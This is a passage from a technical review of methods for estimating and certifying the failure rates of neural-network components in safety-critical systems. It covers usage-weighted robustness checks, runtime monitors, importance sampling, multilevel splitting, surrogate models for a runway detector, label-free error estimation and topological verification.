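Both groups therefore compressed the images with a variational autoencoder, a pair of neural networks trained together. One network reduces an image to a few numbers, and the other reconstructs an image from them. The groups used eight numbers per image for MNIST and sixteen for CIFAR-10, a set of 60,000 small colour photographs in ten classes. They estimated density in the compressed space, then checked robustness around each image in pixel space.

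Eight dimensions are still a lot for density estimation. With ten bands in each, there are 100 million boxes, and 70,000 images can occupy fewer than one in a thousand of them. In the empty boxes, the estimated share of use depends on the shape and width of the bumps. If every logged image lies at one point on an axis and the condition that matters lies one unit away, widening a Gaussian bump from 0.2 to 0.3 raises the estimated density at that condition about 700-fold. The usual choice is the width that best predicts held-out data, which contain hardly any images from the tail.

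Compression can also discard important details. Dong and colleagues report that their autoencoder preserved the main features of objects and blurred the less important background. A truck two kilometres away covers only a few pixels and might well be blurred too. "Clear" and "obstructed" images would then have nearly the same code, and no density estimate could measure how often each occurs.

The assessor must also decide which regions to check. Zhao and colleagues ranked cells in the compressed space by estimated use and checked the most used ones. They suggest continuing until the checked cells cover, say, 99% of use, and assigning the rest either an error probability of 1 or the average of the checked cells. In the three-cell example, A and B make up 99% of use. Assigning C an error probability of 1 gives *p* ≈ 1%, fifteen times the true value, while assigning it the average gives 1.8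 in 10,000, nearly three quarters below the true value.

Dong and colleagues instead drew regions at random from those centred on images in the data set, and took an average weighted by estimated density. This seems to count common inputs twice. If the data set reflects expected use, common inputs already appear more often among the regions drawn, so a plain average would be right. In the three-cell example, with cells of equal size, weighting again would give 1.15 in 10,000 instead of 6.8, because it nearly removes cell C from the average. Dong and colleagues also plotted the plain average, which was much higher than the weighted one for MNIST.

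### Results on benchmarks and vehicles

Robustness checks traditionally test whether a region contains any misclassified input. Dong and colleagues instead measure what share of the region is misclassified, an approach now covered by a guide, *Probabilistic Robustness in Deep Learning* (2025). They argue that every practical application tolerates some risk, so a single misclassified input shouldn't be enough to fail a region. For the region around one MNIST image, they estimated a share of 6 × 10⁻¹⁹, while a formal verification tool could not prove the same region free of errors.

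Random sampling would almost never find such rare errors, so they used adaptive multilevel splitting, which approaches the rare event in stages. About a tenth of the samples at each stage reach the next, and multiplying these fractions gives the event's probability. A one-in-a-million event then takes about six stages, whereas random sampling would need millions of samples.

They assessed an ordinary network and an adversarially trained one on each data set. Adversarial training uses images altered to fool the network. The computing times below are their reported seconds per region multiplied by the number of regions.

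| Network | Ordinary test error | Estimated *p* | Regions checked | Computing time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ordinary | 2.35% | 0.047% | 70,000 | about 8 hours |
| MNIST, adversarially trained | 2.12% | 0.018% | 70,000 | about 8 hours |
| CIFAR-10, ordinary | 8.54% | 31.5% | 25,000 | about 47 hours |
| CIFAR-10, adversarially trained | 16.28% | 9.7% | 25,000 | about 47 hours |

The reliability estimates are hard to interpret. On CIFAR-10, the adversarially trained network makes almost twice as many errors on ordinary photographs as the other network, yet its estimated reliability is three times as high. This is probably because the model treats every image in a region as equally likely. Nearly all of those images are photographs with random pixel noise that a working camera would seldom produce. The estimates may fairly measure how each network handles noise, but an operator whose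 camera delivers clean images would get fewer errors from the network with the lower estimate.

The two versions of the method also give different estimates. For an MNIST network with the same training and test errors, Zhao and colleagues had earlier estimated *p* at 3.65%, 77 times the later figure. The later version changed both the regions and the way of averaging, and a certifier would need to know which change accounts for the difference.

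Dong and colleagues also applied the method to two vehicles. One, a simulated underwater robot, followed a route through a tank and had to recognise six objects, including a pipe, an oil barrel and a docking cage. The researchers compressed each image from 196,608 values to eight. Adversarial training reduced the detector's mean average precision from 0.92 to 0.85 (the score ranges from 0 to 1 and is higher when a detector finds more objects with fewer false alarms). The estimated error probability nevertheless fell.

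The other vehicle was a physical ground robot that had to recognise five kinds of traffic sign. Adversarial training reduced the score from 0.99 to 0.80 overall, and from 0.99 to 0.52 for one-way signs. This time Dong and colleagues concluded that such a large loss of accuracy can outweigh the gain in robustness and make the network less reliable. They plotted the failure estimates for both vehicles as curves but did not compare them with the number of errors the vehicles later made.

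They did compare estimates for a medical tool that predicts how severe COVID-19 will be in cancer patients. The tool has only eleven inputs, so it was simple enough to assess with 100,000 plain random samples, and the two estimates agreed. Since both calculations appear to use the same assumptions about inputs and labels, the agreement supports the sampling method more than the assumptions.

### A guarantee for the monitored network

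Three of the researchers behind the cell model later took part in a broader critique. Bensalem, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems*, argue that existing methods don't deliver provable guarantees. The guarantee they want is statistical, and says that the error probability is at most *ε* with confidence greater than 1 − *δ*:

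$$P(\text{err}\le\varepsilon)>1-\delta$$

They argue against relying on earlier methods. Formal verification that bounds a network's behaviour works for up to about 10,000 neurons, while modern networks have millions. Neuron coverage correlates only weakly with defects. Testing with more realistic images uncovers more meaningful faults but doesn't prove that none remain. They also think it unlikely that any network alone could earn the confidence in possible perfection that engineers sometimes have in conventional software, because attackers so easily find inputs that fool networks.

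They are less clear about the cell model, which they cite as providing a statistical guarantee and draw on in their own scheme. Its confidence figure holds only if the labels and the estimated profile are right, so a certifier would have to check both before accepting it as a guarantee.

Their proposal has two steps. Engineers first state the whole system's requirements in temporal logic, a formal language for what must hold over time, and test the system in simulation, where they can safely stage fog or a crash. For the aircraft, a requirement might be that it abandons the landing within two seconds whenever the runway is obstructed. Meeting this requirement depends on the classifier being right, so the engineers then bound how often it is wrong. If its failures are unrelated to those of other components, one error probability for all inputs is enough. If the failures may coincide, for instance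 because haze affects both the camera and a laser sensor, the engineers need a bound for the particular input.

Bensalem and colleagues would obtain the bounds by attaching a runtime monitor, a program that checks each decision as the network makes it. The monitor's builders record the network's internal responses to known images, group similar responses and draw a box around each group. In service, the monitor accepts a decision if the network's response falls in a box that represents correct decisions and rejects it if the response falls in a box that represents mistakes. The monitor would need bounds on the error probability inside each box and on how often it misjudges whether an input belongs in the known boxes.

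For the bound inside a box, they suggest Hoeffding's inequality, a general theorem about averages of independent samples. If *n* samples from the box contain no errors, it gives

$$\varepsilon=\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}$$

At 95% confidence, 1,000 error-free samples limit the error probability to 3.9%. By the same method, showing that it is below 1 in 10,000 would take about 150 million samples in a single box. The zero-failure bound would require only 29,956, provided none of them produced an error. The samples also have to be new, because each box is drawn to fit the samples used to make it.

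Bensalem and colleagues leave combining the two kinds of bound to future work. This is difficult partly because there are so many boxes. With 1,000 boxes and 95% confidence in each, up to 50 of the bounds could be expected to be false. A simple remedy is to demand 99.995% confidence for every box, which raises the zero-failure requirement to about 99,000 samples per box, or 99 million in total. They also acknowledge that the monitor can make the network less useful in service, since rejecting every input would make the network perfectly safe but unusable. On final approach, each rejection leaves the pilot or another system to decide whether the runway is clear.

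### From cells to kinds of task

More recent work keeps the weighting by use but drops the geometric cells. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues, who cite the cell model, divide a language model's inputs into recognisable kinds of task. They test it on benchmark questions with known answers, so the assessor doesn't have to estimate a density over raw inputs or take labels from the system under test. However, their method no longer checks small variations around each input. Salako and Muhammad avoid the partition by assessing a classifier within one fixed part of its operation, where they assume a stable profile.

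This weighting still requires an estimate of the shares of use. *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* (2026) describes an evaluation with the language-model method in which OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 90.9% on one set of reading questions and 55.2% on another. A user who asks four questions of the easier kind for every one of the harder kind would get correct answers about 84% of the time, and a user with the opposite mix about 62%. Changing only the assumed mix also substantially changed the reliability inferred in the evaluation, but the usage profiles were illustrative rather than measured.

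## The case for learned estimators of rare failures

Operational tests and robustness checks both require many runs of the component. A run takes few resources if the component only has to classify a stored image, but many more if a flight simulator has to render the scene or a car has to drive. Advocates of learned estimators want to use machine learning to reduce the resources needed. Some use it to choose which runs to make, and others use it to infer the error rate from unlabelled images.

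The zero-failure bound takes about 3/*p* runs because it only sets an upper limit. Estimating *p* itself takes more. With *n* independent runs, the standard error of the measured failure rate, as a fraction of *p*, is

$$\sqrt{\frac{1-p}{np}}\approx\frac{1}{\sqrt{np}}$$

Here *np* is the expected number of failures, so a relative standard error of 10% takes about 100 failures. If *p* is 1 in a million, that means 100 million runs, or more than three years on one machine at a second per run. *SCARCE* (2026) gives a figure of about 10 million runs for 1 in 100,000. With a standard error of 10%, the estimate is still off by more than 10% about a third of the time. Getting within 10% at 95% confidence takes nearly four times as many runs.

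### Importance sampling

In importance sampling, the tester stages difficult conditions more often than they occur in use, and then counts each failure for correspondingly less. If *Q* is the operational profile and *R* is the distribution the tester actually draws from, the estimate is

$$\hat p=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{Q(x_i)}{R(x_i)}\,\mathbf{1}[x_i\text{ fails}]$$

Suppose the runway finder errs only when a low sun shines through haze. These conditions occur on 1 approach in 10,000, and the finder then gets 1 image in 100 wrong, so *p* is 1 in a million. A tester who knows this can include low sun and haze in half of the simulated runs. That is 5,000 times as often as in use, so the tester weights each failure by 1/5,000. In 20,000 runs the tester can expect 100 failures, which give the same 10% precision as 100 million plain runs.

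The saving depends on the choice of *R*. *Surrogate-Guided Adaptive Importance Sampling for Failure Probability Estimation* (Renganathan and Booth, 2026) shows that with the ideal *R*, a single run would give *p* exactly. This *R* contains only failing inputs, in the proportions in which they occur in use, but constructing it requires already knowing *p*, so practical methods approximate it. A poor approximation can be worse than plain sampling, because a failure that the tester draws too rarely gets a very large weight when it is drawn.

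### Multilevel splitting

Multilevel splitting, which Dong and colleagues used for their robustness estimates, needs no prior guess about where the failures are. It needs a score for how close each run came to failing. For the runway finder, the score could be the sideways error minus five metres, so that a run fails when its score reaches zero. Webb, Rainforth and colleagues (2018), in *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness*, adapted the method to neural networks:

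1. Draw 10,000 inputs and score each one.
2. Set a level that a tenth of them reach, and discard the rest.
3. Copy the survivors until there are 10,000 again. Move each copy by a series of small random steps, rejecting any step that would take it below the level.
4. Repeat with higher levels until the level reaches zero, then multiply the fractions that survived at each stage.

If the network cannot fail, the levels creep upwards forever. Webb and colleagues therefore stop when the running estimate drops below a chosen threshold, and report zero.

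They tested the method on a small network that predicts whether two cars will collide. Formal verification had already identified the 172 of 500 properties that the network could violate. Splitting found a violation of all 172. Plain sampling with 10 billion inputs missed the eight rarest and took about three minutes per property, while splitting typically took three seconds.

The method can still require a lot of computation. Webb and colleagues moved each copy 1,000 times per level, so a one-in-a-million failure would take about 60 million evaluations of the network, compared with 100 million for plain sampling. The savings are larger for rarer failures, because each further factor of ten adds only another 10 million evaluations. On this network, 100 moves per level worked about as well, which would reduce the total to 6 million. That many runs is practical for a network that takes microseconds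 to evaluate, but hardly for a flight simulator.

The score also has to rise gradually as images get closer to causing a failure. If the runway finder suddenly locks onto a taxiway, images that differ only slightly from those that cause this failure may all have small errors, and splitting is likely to discard them in favour of images that came closer to failing in some other way.

### A surrogate for a runway detector

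A surrogate saves more runs by predicting the outcomes of runs nobody has made. *Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems* (Moss, Kochenderfer and colleagues, 2023) applied one to a real network much like the runway finder. The network, from a company called Xwing that was working on an autonomous cargo aircraft, marks the corners of the runway in images from a forward camera. A failure was an image in which the network missed the runway.

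They generated the images in the flight simulator X-Plane, varying the angle of the approach path (1 to 7 degrees) and the distance to the runway (0.1 to 4 nautical miles). For the operational profile, they assumed angles clustered around 3 degrees, with a standard deviation of half a degree, and gave more weight to short distances. The surrogate was a Gaussian process, a statistical model that predicts the result at an untested point from the results at nearby tested points. It also estimates the uncertainty of each prediction, which grows with distance from the tested points.

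Each round of the search adds three simulated images:

- One comes from where the surrogate is least certain. At first the search favours conditions that are common in use, but this preference fades.
- One comes from the predicted boundary between success and failure.
- One is a random draw from the predicted failure region, weighted by expected use.

The detector processes the three images, and the surrogate is refitted to all the results so far. After 333 rounds, the detector had failed on 571 of 999 images, compared with about six failures expected from plain sampling. The estimated failure probability was 5.8 in 1,000 and had settled after just over 400 images.

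Nobody knows the detector's true failure probability, so the evidence for the method's accuracy comes from three artificial problems with known answers. Moss and colleagues fitted the same kind of surrogate to 999 points selected in different ways. The table gives each estimate's error as a fraction of the true value.

| Selection of points | One curved region | Two separate squares | Three separate regions |
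|---|---|---|---|
| Regular grid | 58% | 26% | 0.3% |
| Uniformly at random | 26% | 17% | 4.9% |
| Guided by the surrogate | 0.7% | 0.7% | 0.1% |

These are good results, but the runway case is easy for a certifier to check. Its failure probability of 5.8 in 1,000 is thousands of times higher than the rates that make plain sampling impractical. A certifier could have estimated it to within 10% from about 17,000 randomly drawn images and used that estimate to check the surrogate. Moss and colleagues compared their method with plain sampling only on other test problems.

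For a detector that always gives the same output for the same image, the method calculates the final figure by laying a 500 × 500 grid over the two quantities and adding up the expected use of every point where the surrogate predicts failure. The detector's real outputs affect the result only through the surrogate, so the figure also isn't an importance-sampling estimate in the strict sense. For systems whose outcome varies by chance, Moss and colleagues do reweight the real outputs.

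They suggest adding roll angle, time of day, weather and airport. With six quantities, the same grid would have about 10¹⁶ points, too many to sum over, so they suggest adaptive importance sampling instead. Fitting the Gaussian process would also get harder, because its computing time grows with the cube of the number of runs. They stress that the estimate depends heavily on the assumed operational profile, which they would prefer to learn from flight data. In 2023 they reported that the method was supplementing the FAA certification process for the cargo aircraft, alongside the conventional software procedures.

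More recent methods are designed to get more from each run. Renganathan and Booth use every real run both to improve the surrogate and to compute the reweighted estimate, and aim to need only hundreds of runs instead of thousands. *Integration of local and global surrogates for failure probability estimation* (Gaymann, Cardenas and Jo, 2026) combines a surrogate for the whole input space with local ones near the failure boundary, where prediction errors distort the estimate most.

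### Traffic that learns to cause crashes

On the road, a test run involves other drivers, whose possible manoeuvres are far too numerous for a two-dimensional map. Feng, Sun and colleagues trained the surrounding traffic instead (*Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*, *Nature*, 2023). Their simulated cars normally drive as people do in recorded traffic. At selected moments, one makes a hostile move, such as cutting in, with a probability set by a neural network. Importance sampling then weights each crash by how likely the same manoeuvres would be in ordinary traffic.

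Crashes are so rare that ordinary reinforcement learning, which trains by trial and reward, learned nothing useful in a comparison run. Feng and colleagues removed the simulated time steps at which no crash was close, more than 99% of the total, and trained on the rest.

In their basic experiment, an autonomous car drove 400 metres on a two-lane highway. It crashed in about 1.6 of every 10 million runs in ordinary traffic, and in 3.2 of every 1,000 in the trained traffic. Estimating the crash rate to within 30% took 190 million ordinary runs but 91,000 trained ones on average. The trained traffic was also about a thousand times more efficient than ordinary traffic for testing a second driving program that it had not been trained against. They then tested a real car in virtual traffic on two test tracks and reached the same precision after 156 and 117 runs. They estimated that ordinary testing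 there would take more than 20 million runs.

The experiments varied only the road layout and the behaviour of other vehicles. Feng and colleagues say weather and other conditions could be added, given enough data. The track results also warrant some caution, because 156 runs give few chances to observe a crash that the trained traffic does not provoke.

*Adaptive Testing Environment Generation for Connected and Automated Vehicles* (2024) applied dense reinforcement learning to adaptive test environments. Feng's group also applied dense learning to the cars themselves, judging by the title of *Breaking through safety performance stagnation in autonomous vehicles with dense learning*, which is cited in *Recoverability policy editing for closed-loop safety in autonomous driving* (2026). Other researchers look for varied failures. *Coverage Aware Active Evaluation for Failure Discovery with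 Paired Systems* (2026) uses a stand-in that is easier to test, such as a simulator, to choose tests for the real system. In trials on driving, robot manipulation and a four-legged robot, it found more failures, and more kinds of failure, than random sampling did. Developers can use the resulting list to fix the system, but the list doesn't give certifiers a failure rate.

### Estimating error without labels

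All these searches require a way to determine whether a run has failed. In simulation, the correct answer is known because the simulator sets the runway's position. Images recorded in service are unlabelled, and labelling them by hand is slow. Label-free estimators are designed to infer the error rate from the network's behaviour on these unlabelled images.

Confidence is the simplest signal. The network that labels runways "clear" or "obstructed" gives each answer a confidence score between 0 and 1. If the scores average 0.98 over a month of images, the estimated error rate is 2%. This works if the network is right 98% of the time when its score is 0.98, which developers can check only on labelled data. *Confidence and Dispersity as Signals* (2025) adds a second signal, how widely the answers spread over the possible classes.

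Other estimators infer error rates from how often two models disagree. If two networks each err on 1% of images, independently of each other, they disagree on about 2%, and halving the disagreement gives the error rate. But if they make the same mistakes, they never disagree, and the estimate is zero. Networks trained on the same images may well share mistakes, much as Butler and Finelli feared for separately written programs.

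A third signal comes from the training data. Jiang, Kim and colleagues (2018), in *To Trust Or Not To Trust A Classifier*, proposed the trust score, which measures how well a classifier's answer agrees with that of a modified nearest-neighbour classifier. It compares an image's distance from training examples of the predicted class with its distance from the nearest other class. If the classifier calls an image "clear" but the image lies twice as close to the obstructed examples as to the clear ones, the score is low. Jiang and colleagues found that the score identified right and wrong answers more precisely than the classifier's own confidence. They also proved, under mild assumptions about the data, that when the score is high, the classifier probably agrees with the best possible classifier. *Birds of a Feather Trust Together* (2022) uses both an image's neighbours and the classifier's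 own output.

The trust score ranks individual answers, so turning it into an error rate requires labelled examples. Other methods also learn how to estimate the error rate. An evaluator trained on many labelled data sets predicts a network's accuracy from measurements of the shift between old and new data. *Learning to Evaluate* (2026) says that such evaluators adapt poorly to a network of a new design, and proposes training them to adapt. Some researchers hope to predict the error from the topology of the network itself.

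These estimates are weakest after conditions have changed, which is when certifiers would most want them. *Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation* (2026) argues that a network's biases grow when the data shift, so estimates based only on the network's own outputs diverge from its true performance. Its method also uses the predictions of a large, general-purpose model. In the paper's experiments, this gave consistently better estimates than earlier methods, but it makes the certifier depend on another network whose errors are also unknown.

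Reweighting handles one kind of change. If developers know the error rates in clear air and in haze, they can predict the rate at a new airport from its share of hazy images, without marking the runway in any of the new images. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026) points out that such methods commonly assume that only the mix of inputs has changed, and that a given input still has the same right answer. A camera knocked out of position breaks that assumption. Every image still looks like a normal approach, but the same image now corresponds to a different runway position. The runway finder could be wrong on every image without any change in its confidence, its agreement with a second network or the distance from its inputs to the training data.

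Even in stable conditions, accuracy estimation is too coarse for a high-criticality function. An estimate right to within half a percentage point is useful for a classifier that is 90% accurate, but it cannot distinguish 1 error in 1,000 from 1 in 100,000. A more modest use is to raise an alarm when a classifier becomes less accurate in service, and *Suitability Filter* (2025) sets out a statistical test for this, again without labels. An operator could use the test to decide when to stop relying on an old reliability figure, although it can't supply a new one.

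### The failure region that nobody visited

When a search misses a failure region, it produces a low estimate of the failure probability, and the stated uncertainty does not reflect the omission. Arief, Bai and colleagues (2021) proved in *Certifiable Deep Importance Sampling for Rare-Event Simulation of Black-Box Systems* that this can happen even with an unbiased estimator, one whose average over infinitely many repeated campaigns equals the true probability.

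Their proof uses a quantity that follows a bell curve and causes failures at both ends. For example, suppose the runway finder fails when crosswind exceeds 4 standard deviations from the left or 3.6 from the right. The true failure probability is about 19 in 100,000, and five sixths of it comes from the right. A tester who knows only about failures from the left centres the simulated winds on 4 standard deviations from that side. After 10,000 runs, the estimate will be about 3.2 in 100,000, with a standard error of 2%. The estimator is still unbiased because a failure from the right would carry a weight of at least five billion, but each run has only about a 1 in 70 trillion chance of drawing one.

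When Feng and colleagues let the hostile traffic generate its own training data as it learned, the resulting test environment underestimated the crash rate. They fixed this by collecting the data with a separate, unchanging driving policy. They could recognise the problem because they had also simulated 234 million ordinary runs, which the method is supposed to make unnecessary. *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) tests two search methods on commercial driving software and leaves mode collapse, in which a search keeps returning to the same kind of failure, for future work.

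Advocates reply that the search can be forced to explore, and the results of Moss and colleagues support this. On the problem with two separate squares, with only 90 runs, refining the boundary alone gave an estimate that was off by 94%. Exploration alone was off by 4.4%, and all three rules together by 3.6%. Renganathan and Booth criticise an earlier surrogate method because it can miss isolated failure regions, and they always draw some runs from the operational profile. They prove that their runs eventually cover the whole input space, but only as the number of runs grows without limit, and they aim to stop after a few hundred.

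The haze example shows how little a finite amount of exploration may reveal. Half of its 20,000 runs were ordinary approaches. Suppose an unknown fault adds five failures per million approaches, so that the true *p* is 6 in a million. The 10,000 ordinary runs have about a 5% chance of triggering the fault. In the other 95% of campaigns, the tester reports 1 in a million, give or take 10%. Systematic exploration is more efficient than random exploration, but with six quantities, trying every combination of ten values for each takes a million runs.

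Arief and colleagues propose calculating an upper bound on *p* instead of a precise estimate. They train a classifier to outline a region that is certain to contain every failure, then estimate the probability of that region. A weak classifier makes the bound looser but still valid. The certainty depends on an assumption they call orthogonal monotonicity: if the system fails at some point, it also fails at every point that is more extreme in all respects. Thicker haze plausibly makes every error worse, but brightness violates the assumption because both glare and darkness can hide a runway. In its basic form, the assumption also rules out separate failure regions, and Moss and colleagues found several in the runway detector with only two quantities.

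An independent confirmation run avoids such assumptions. Once the search is over, the tester draws fresh cases from the operational profile and counts the failures, ignoring the surrogate. The zero-failure bound then applies again, so confirming a claim of 1 in a million at 95% confidence takes about three million runs without a failure. Ruling out a true rate ten times higher than the claim takes about 300,000. This smaller test may be feasible in simulation, and it seems to me the least a certifier should ask for, but it gives up much of the reduction in test runs that the surrogate provided.

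None of these replies deals with the difference between the simulator and the world. Moss and colleagues suggest flying a representative selection of the simulated approaches that are safe to fly, and comparing the detector's outputs. The comparison limits what the simulation can support. If *d* is the probability that the real and simulated outcomes differ on an approach drawn from use, then

$$p_{\text{real}}\le p_{\text{simulated}}+d$$

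If 3,000 independent real approaches all match their simulated copies, *d* is below 1 in 1,000 at 95% confidence. The bound on the real failure probability is then about 1 in 1,000, even if the simulated probability is 1 in a million. To support a bound of about 1 in a million this way, the team would need about three million matched approaches, as many as it would need to test the detector in flight without a simulator.

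## The case for verifying regions with geometry and topology

A simulated or real landing approach tests the runway finder only on individual images, and the finder can still fail on images that lie between them. Some engineers therefore want to establish properties for whole regions of inputs, using tools from geometry and topology. Topology is the study of features of a shape, such as holes and separate pieces, that don't change when the shape is stretched or bent.

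### A ceiling on reliability

The argument starts from the claim that machine learning error rates have a lower limit. *A Geometric Perspective on ML Safety Assurance* (2023) reports that some people believe they cannot fall below "around 10e-2 per inference". *Perspectives on AI-ML Safety Assurance* (Ledinot, Quere and colleagues, 2024) asserts such a limit itself, with "~10e-3" as its example. Both papers set a target of 10e-5 or better, and both deny that development assurance and safety mechanisms around the component can close the gap.

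On a computer, 10e-3 means 10 × 10⁻³, or 1 in 100, but people often write it to mean 10⁻³, or 1 in 1,000. Read literally, the 2023 figure would be 1 error in 10, which an ordinary digit classifier easily beats, so the intended ceilings are probably 1 in 100 and 1 in 1,000, with a target of 1 in 100,000. On either reading, the two papers' ceilings differ by a factor of ten.

Some measured error rates lie between those two ceilings. The plain digit classifier in *Fibres of Failure* (Carlsson, Carlsson and Vejdemo-Johansson, 2018) got 0.95% of its test images wrong, and Moss and colleagues estimated that their runway detector missed about 6 runways in 1,000. Neither group was trying to reach the lowest possible error. More recently, George Pappas of the University of Pennsylvania, quoted in the trade magazine Lab Manager, said that machine-learning researchers may be happy with 95 or 97 percent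 accuracy, while safety-critical systems need errors of 10⁻⁹. Pappas was describing what satisfies researchers, who may be able to do much better.

Newer networks may have passed the ceiling on some tasks, but a standard benchmark could hardly show it. If a network makes no errors on 10,000 test images, we can conclude only that its error rate is below about 3 in 10,000, at 95% confidence. Wrong labels also limit measurement, because if 1 label in 200 is wrong, a perfect network appears to err on 0.5% of images. Part of the plateau may therefore come from these limits on measurement.

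*A Geometric Perspective on ML Safety Assurance* attributes the plateau to the geometry of fitting a function to data and to how practitioners verify the result. For example, infinitely many curves pass through ten given points, and they can differ wildly between the points. Similarly, training fits a network to the right answers at the training images and constrains it only indirectly elsewhere. Testing on further images checks more points but not the space between them. Ledinot and colleagues want to add volume-based specification and verification, drawing on topological data analysis and on set-based methods from control engineering. They call the new field "(Ultra) Reliable Machine Learning" and illustrate their method on image classification.

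### What it means to check a region

In point-based verification, a tester runs the network on one image and compares its output with the label. Volume-based verification is meant to establish statements such as "for every image in this region, the position error is below five metres".

Set-based methods can prove such statements by passing a whole region of inputs through the network at once. Suppose a neuron computes 2*a* − *b*, where *a* lies between 0.4 and 0.6 and *b* between 0.1 and 0.3. Its output must lie between 0.5 and 1.1. Repeating the calculation layer by layer gives an interval that contains every possible output of the network. *Reachability analysis of neural networks using mixed monotonicity* (Meyer, 2021) computes such intervals for networks with a wide range of activation functions, the simple nonlinear steps inside neurons.

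The intervals are safe but can be loose. If two neurons carry the same value, somewhere between 0.4 and 0.6, and a later neuron subtracts one from the other, the true result is always 0. Simple interval arithmetic treats the two values as independent and returns a range from −0.2 to 0.2. Over many layers, this slack can grow until the interval is too wide to prove anything. Meyer tightens the result by analysing parts of the network separately and intersecting the intervals. Liang, Ren and colleagues (2023) use topology to reduce the work. If a network neither tears nor folds a region, the region's boundary becomes the boundary of the set of outputs, so engineers can check that all outputs are safe by computing the outputs for the region's boundary alone.

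All these methods need someone to specify the region first. That is easy for speed and weight, which have ranges, but there is no specification for runway images. Topological data analysis might help, because it describes the shape of a region from examples.

### Persistent homology on four points

Four data points sit at the corners of a square with sides of length 1. We choose a distance *t*, join every two points at most *t* apart, and fill in a triangle whenever all three of its sides are present. We then increase *t*.

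- Below 1, nothing joins, and there are four separate clusters.
- At 1, the sides appear. The four clusters merge into one, and the sides form a loop around an empty middle.
- At √2, or about 1.41, the diagonals appear. The triangles fill the square, and the loop vanishes.

Persistent homology records the scale at which each feature appears and the scale at which it vanishes. Here, three clusters vanish at scale 1, one cluster never vanishes, and one loop lasts from 1 to 1.41. A persistence diagram plots these pairs of scales. With data in three or more dimensions, the method can also record voids, such as the inside of a hollow ball.

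Long-lived features are usually treated as real and short-lived ones as noise. *Graph Representation Learning in Biomedicine* (2021) explains that as the scale grows, noise disappears while important structure persists. The corners of a square are weak evidence of a circular shape, and their loop is short-lived. Thirty evenly spaced points on the circle through those corners give a loop that lasts from scale 0.15 to 1.22.

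Small measurement errors change the result only slightly. If each corner of the square moves by at most 0.05, no distance changes by more than 0.1, so the loop appears between 0.9 and 1.1 and vanishes between about 1.31 and 1.51.

### Topological parallax

Persistent homology describes the data set, but a certifier wants to know about the network. *Topological Parallax* (Smith, Catanzaro and colleagues, 2023) compares the data set with the network. The name comes from astronomy, where observers infer the position of an object they can't reach by viewing it from several places.

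The method applies to any model that accepts or rejects inputs. For the network that labels runway images "clear" or "obstructed", let *X* be a set of clear images that the network labels correctly, *V* the space of all possible images, and *K* the region of images that the network labels "clear". We can check whether any given image lies in *K* by running the network on that image, even though we cannot draw *K* itself.

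Each pair of images in *X* has two distances to compare, the length of the straight line between them in *V* and the length of the shortest path between them that stays inside *K*. If the network accepts every blend of the two images along the line, the distances are equal. If it rejects some of the blends, a path inside *K* has to go around them and is longer, or no such path exists. Smith and colleagues call a rejected region that blocks the direct route a void.

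Voids can be desirable. Averaging an image taken left of the runway's centreline with one from the right gives a double exposure with two faint runways, which no camera would produce on an approach. A good model should reject some blends like this but accept the small variations between similar images. The model's voids should therefore match the long-lived holes in the data.

Two scales, *λ*ₗₒ and *λ*ₕᵢ, summarise how well the model matches the data. The network accepts every straight line between data points up to scale *λ*ₗₒ. Holes that the model never fills correspond to holes in the data that last beyond *λ*ₕᵢ. The model matches the data if the data's long-lived features appear before *λ*ₗₒ and vanish after *λ*ₕᵢ.

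The thirty points on the circle show what verifying a region's geometry and topology adds to an ordinary test. The table compares three models that would each get a perfect score on these points because they accept all thirty. It gives scales as distances between points.

| Region the model accepts | Longest distance with every line accepted (*λ*ₗₒ) | The loop in the model |
|---|---|---|
| Ring with a hole of radius 0.5 | 0.95 | Stays open, matching the data |
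| Full disc | 1.41, the longest distance in the data | Fills in at 1.22, so the model has no hole |
| Thirty tiny islands, one around each point | 0 | Never forms |

For the ring, *λ*ₕᵢ is about 1.05, and the loop in the data lasts from 0.15 to 1.22, so the two match. The disc model is too permissive because it accepts the empty middle. The island model is too strict because it rejects a point halfway between two neighbours.

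In practice, Smith and colleagues sample images along each line and run the network on them. The simplest version checks only the midpoint. They can also estimate how long a detour must be by testing images on a disc perpendicular to the line. If two images are 6 apart, and the network rejects everything on a disc of radius 4 around the midpoint, any path between them inside *K* is at least 10 long.

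This method still checks individual points, so it misses a thin void between two sampled images, whereas Meyer's intervals cover every input in the region. The number of checks also grows with the square of the number of images. A set of 14,000 images has about 98 million pairs, which would take 27 hours to check at one millisecond per pair.

### The stability theorem and the molecule

Camera noise moves every data point a little, so a useful measure should not change much in response. Smith and colleagues prove that theirs doesn't. They say that the data and the model are (*λ*, *δ*, *ω*)-homologically matched if every feature that is present at scale *λ* and has vanished from the data by scale *δ* also vanishes from the model by scale *ω*. A hole that the model keeps open beyond *ω* then has to correspond to one that lasts beyond *δ* in the data. If every data point moves by at most *κ*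 along a path inside *K*, the scales change at worst to

$$(\lambda-\kappa,\ \delta-\kappa,\ \omega+\kappa)$$

The theorem also requires the model to accept every line between the moved points up to scale *λ* − *κ*. Scales are radii, half the distance between points, so the corresponding distances shift by up to 2*κ*.

This protects the result against small errors in existing images. It doesn't cover new images from an airport missing from the data set, because the moved points must correspond one to one with the old ones.

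The main experiment used cyclo-octane, a molecule whose ring of eight carbon atoms can bend into many shapes. Twenty-four numbers describe each shape, but the valid shapes lie near a two-dimensional surface made of a sphere and a Klein bottle (a closed surface with no inside or outside). The persistence diagram showed one long-lived loop and two long-lived voids.

Smith and colleagues then compared two models that recognise valid shapes. One was an ordinary three-layer network, which they trained to near-perfect accuracy in a few minutes. It accepted the straight lines they tested between data points at every distance up to the longest, 3.45. As far as the method could detect, the network had learned a solid region with no holes, much like the full disc. The other model, made up of many small local pieces, accepted every tested line up to a distance of 1.0, and its voids matched the long-lived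 features of the data above about 1.25.

The distance between neighbouring carbon atoms provided an independent check. In the data, it is almost exactly 1.52 ångströms, with a standard deviation of about 0.00004.

| Shapes examined | Range of bond lengths (Å) | Mean (Å) |
|---|---|---|
| Original data | tightly around 1.52 | 1.52 |
| Midpoints of lines shorter than 1.0, which the local model accepts | 1.3844 to 1.5201 | 1.5059 |
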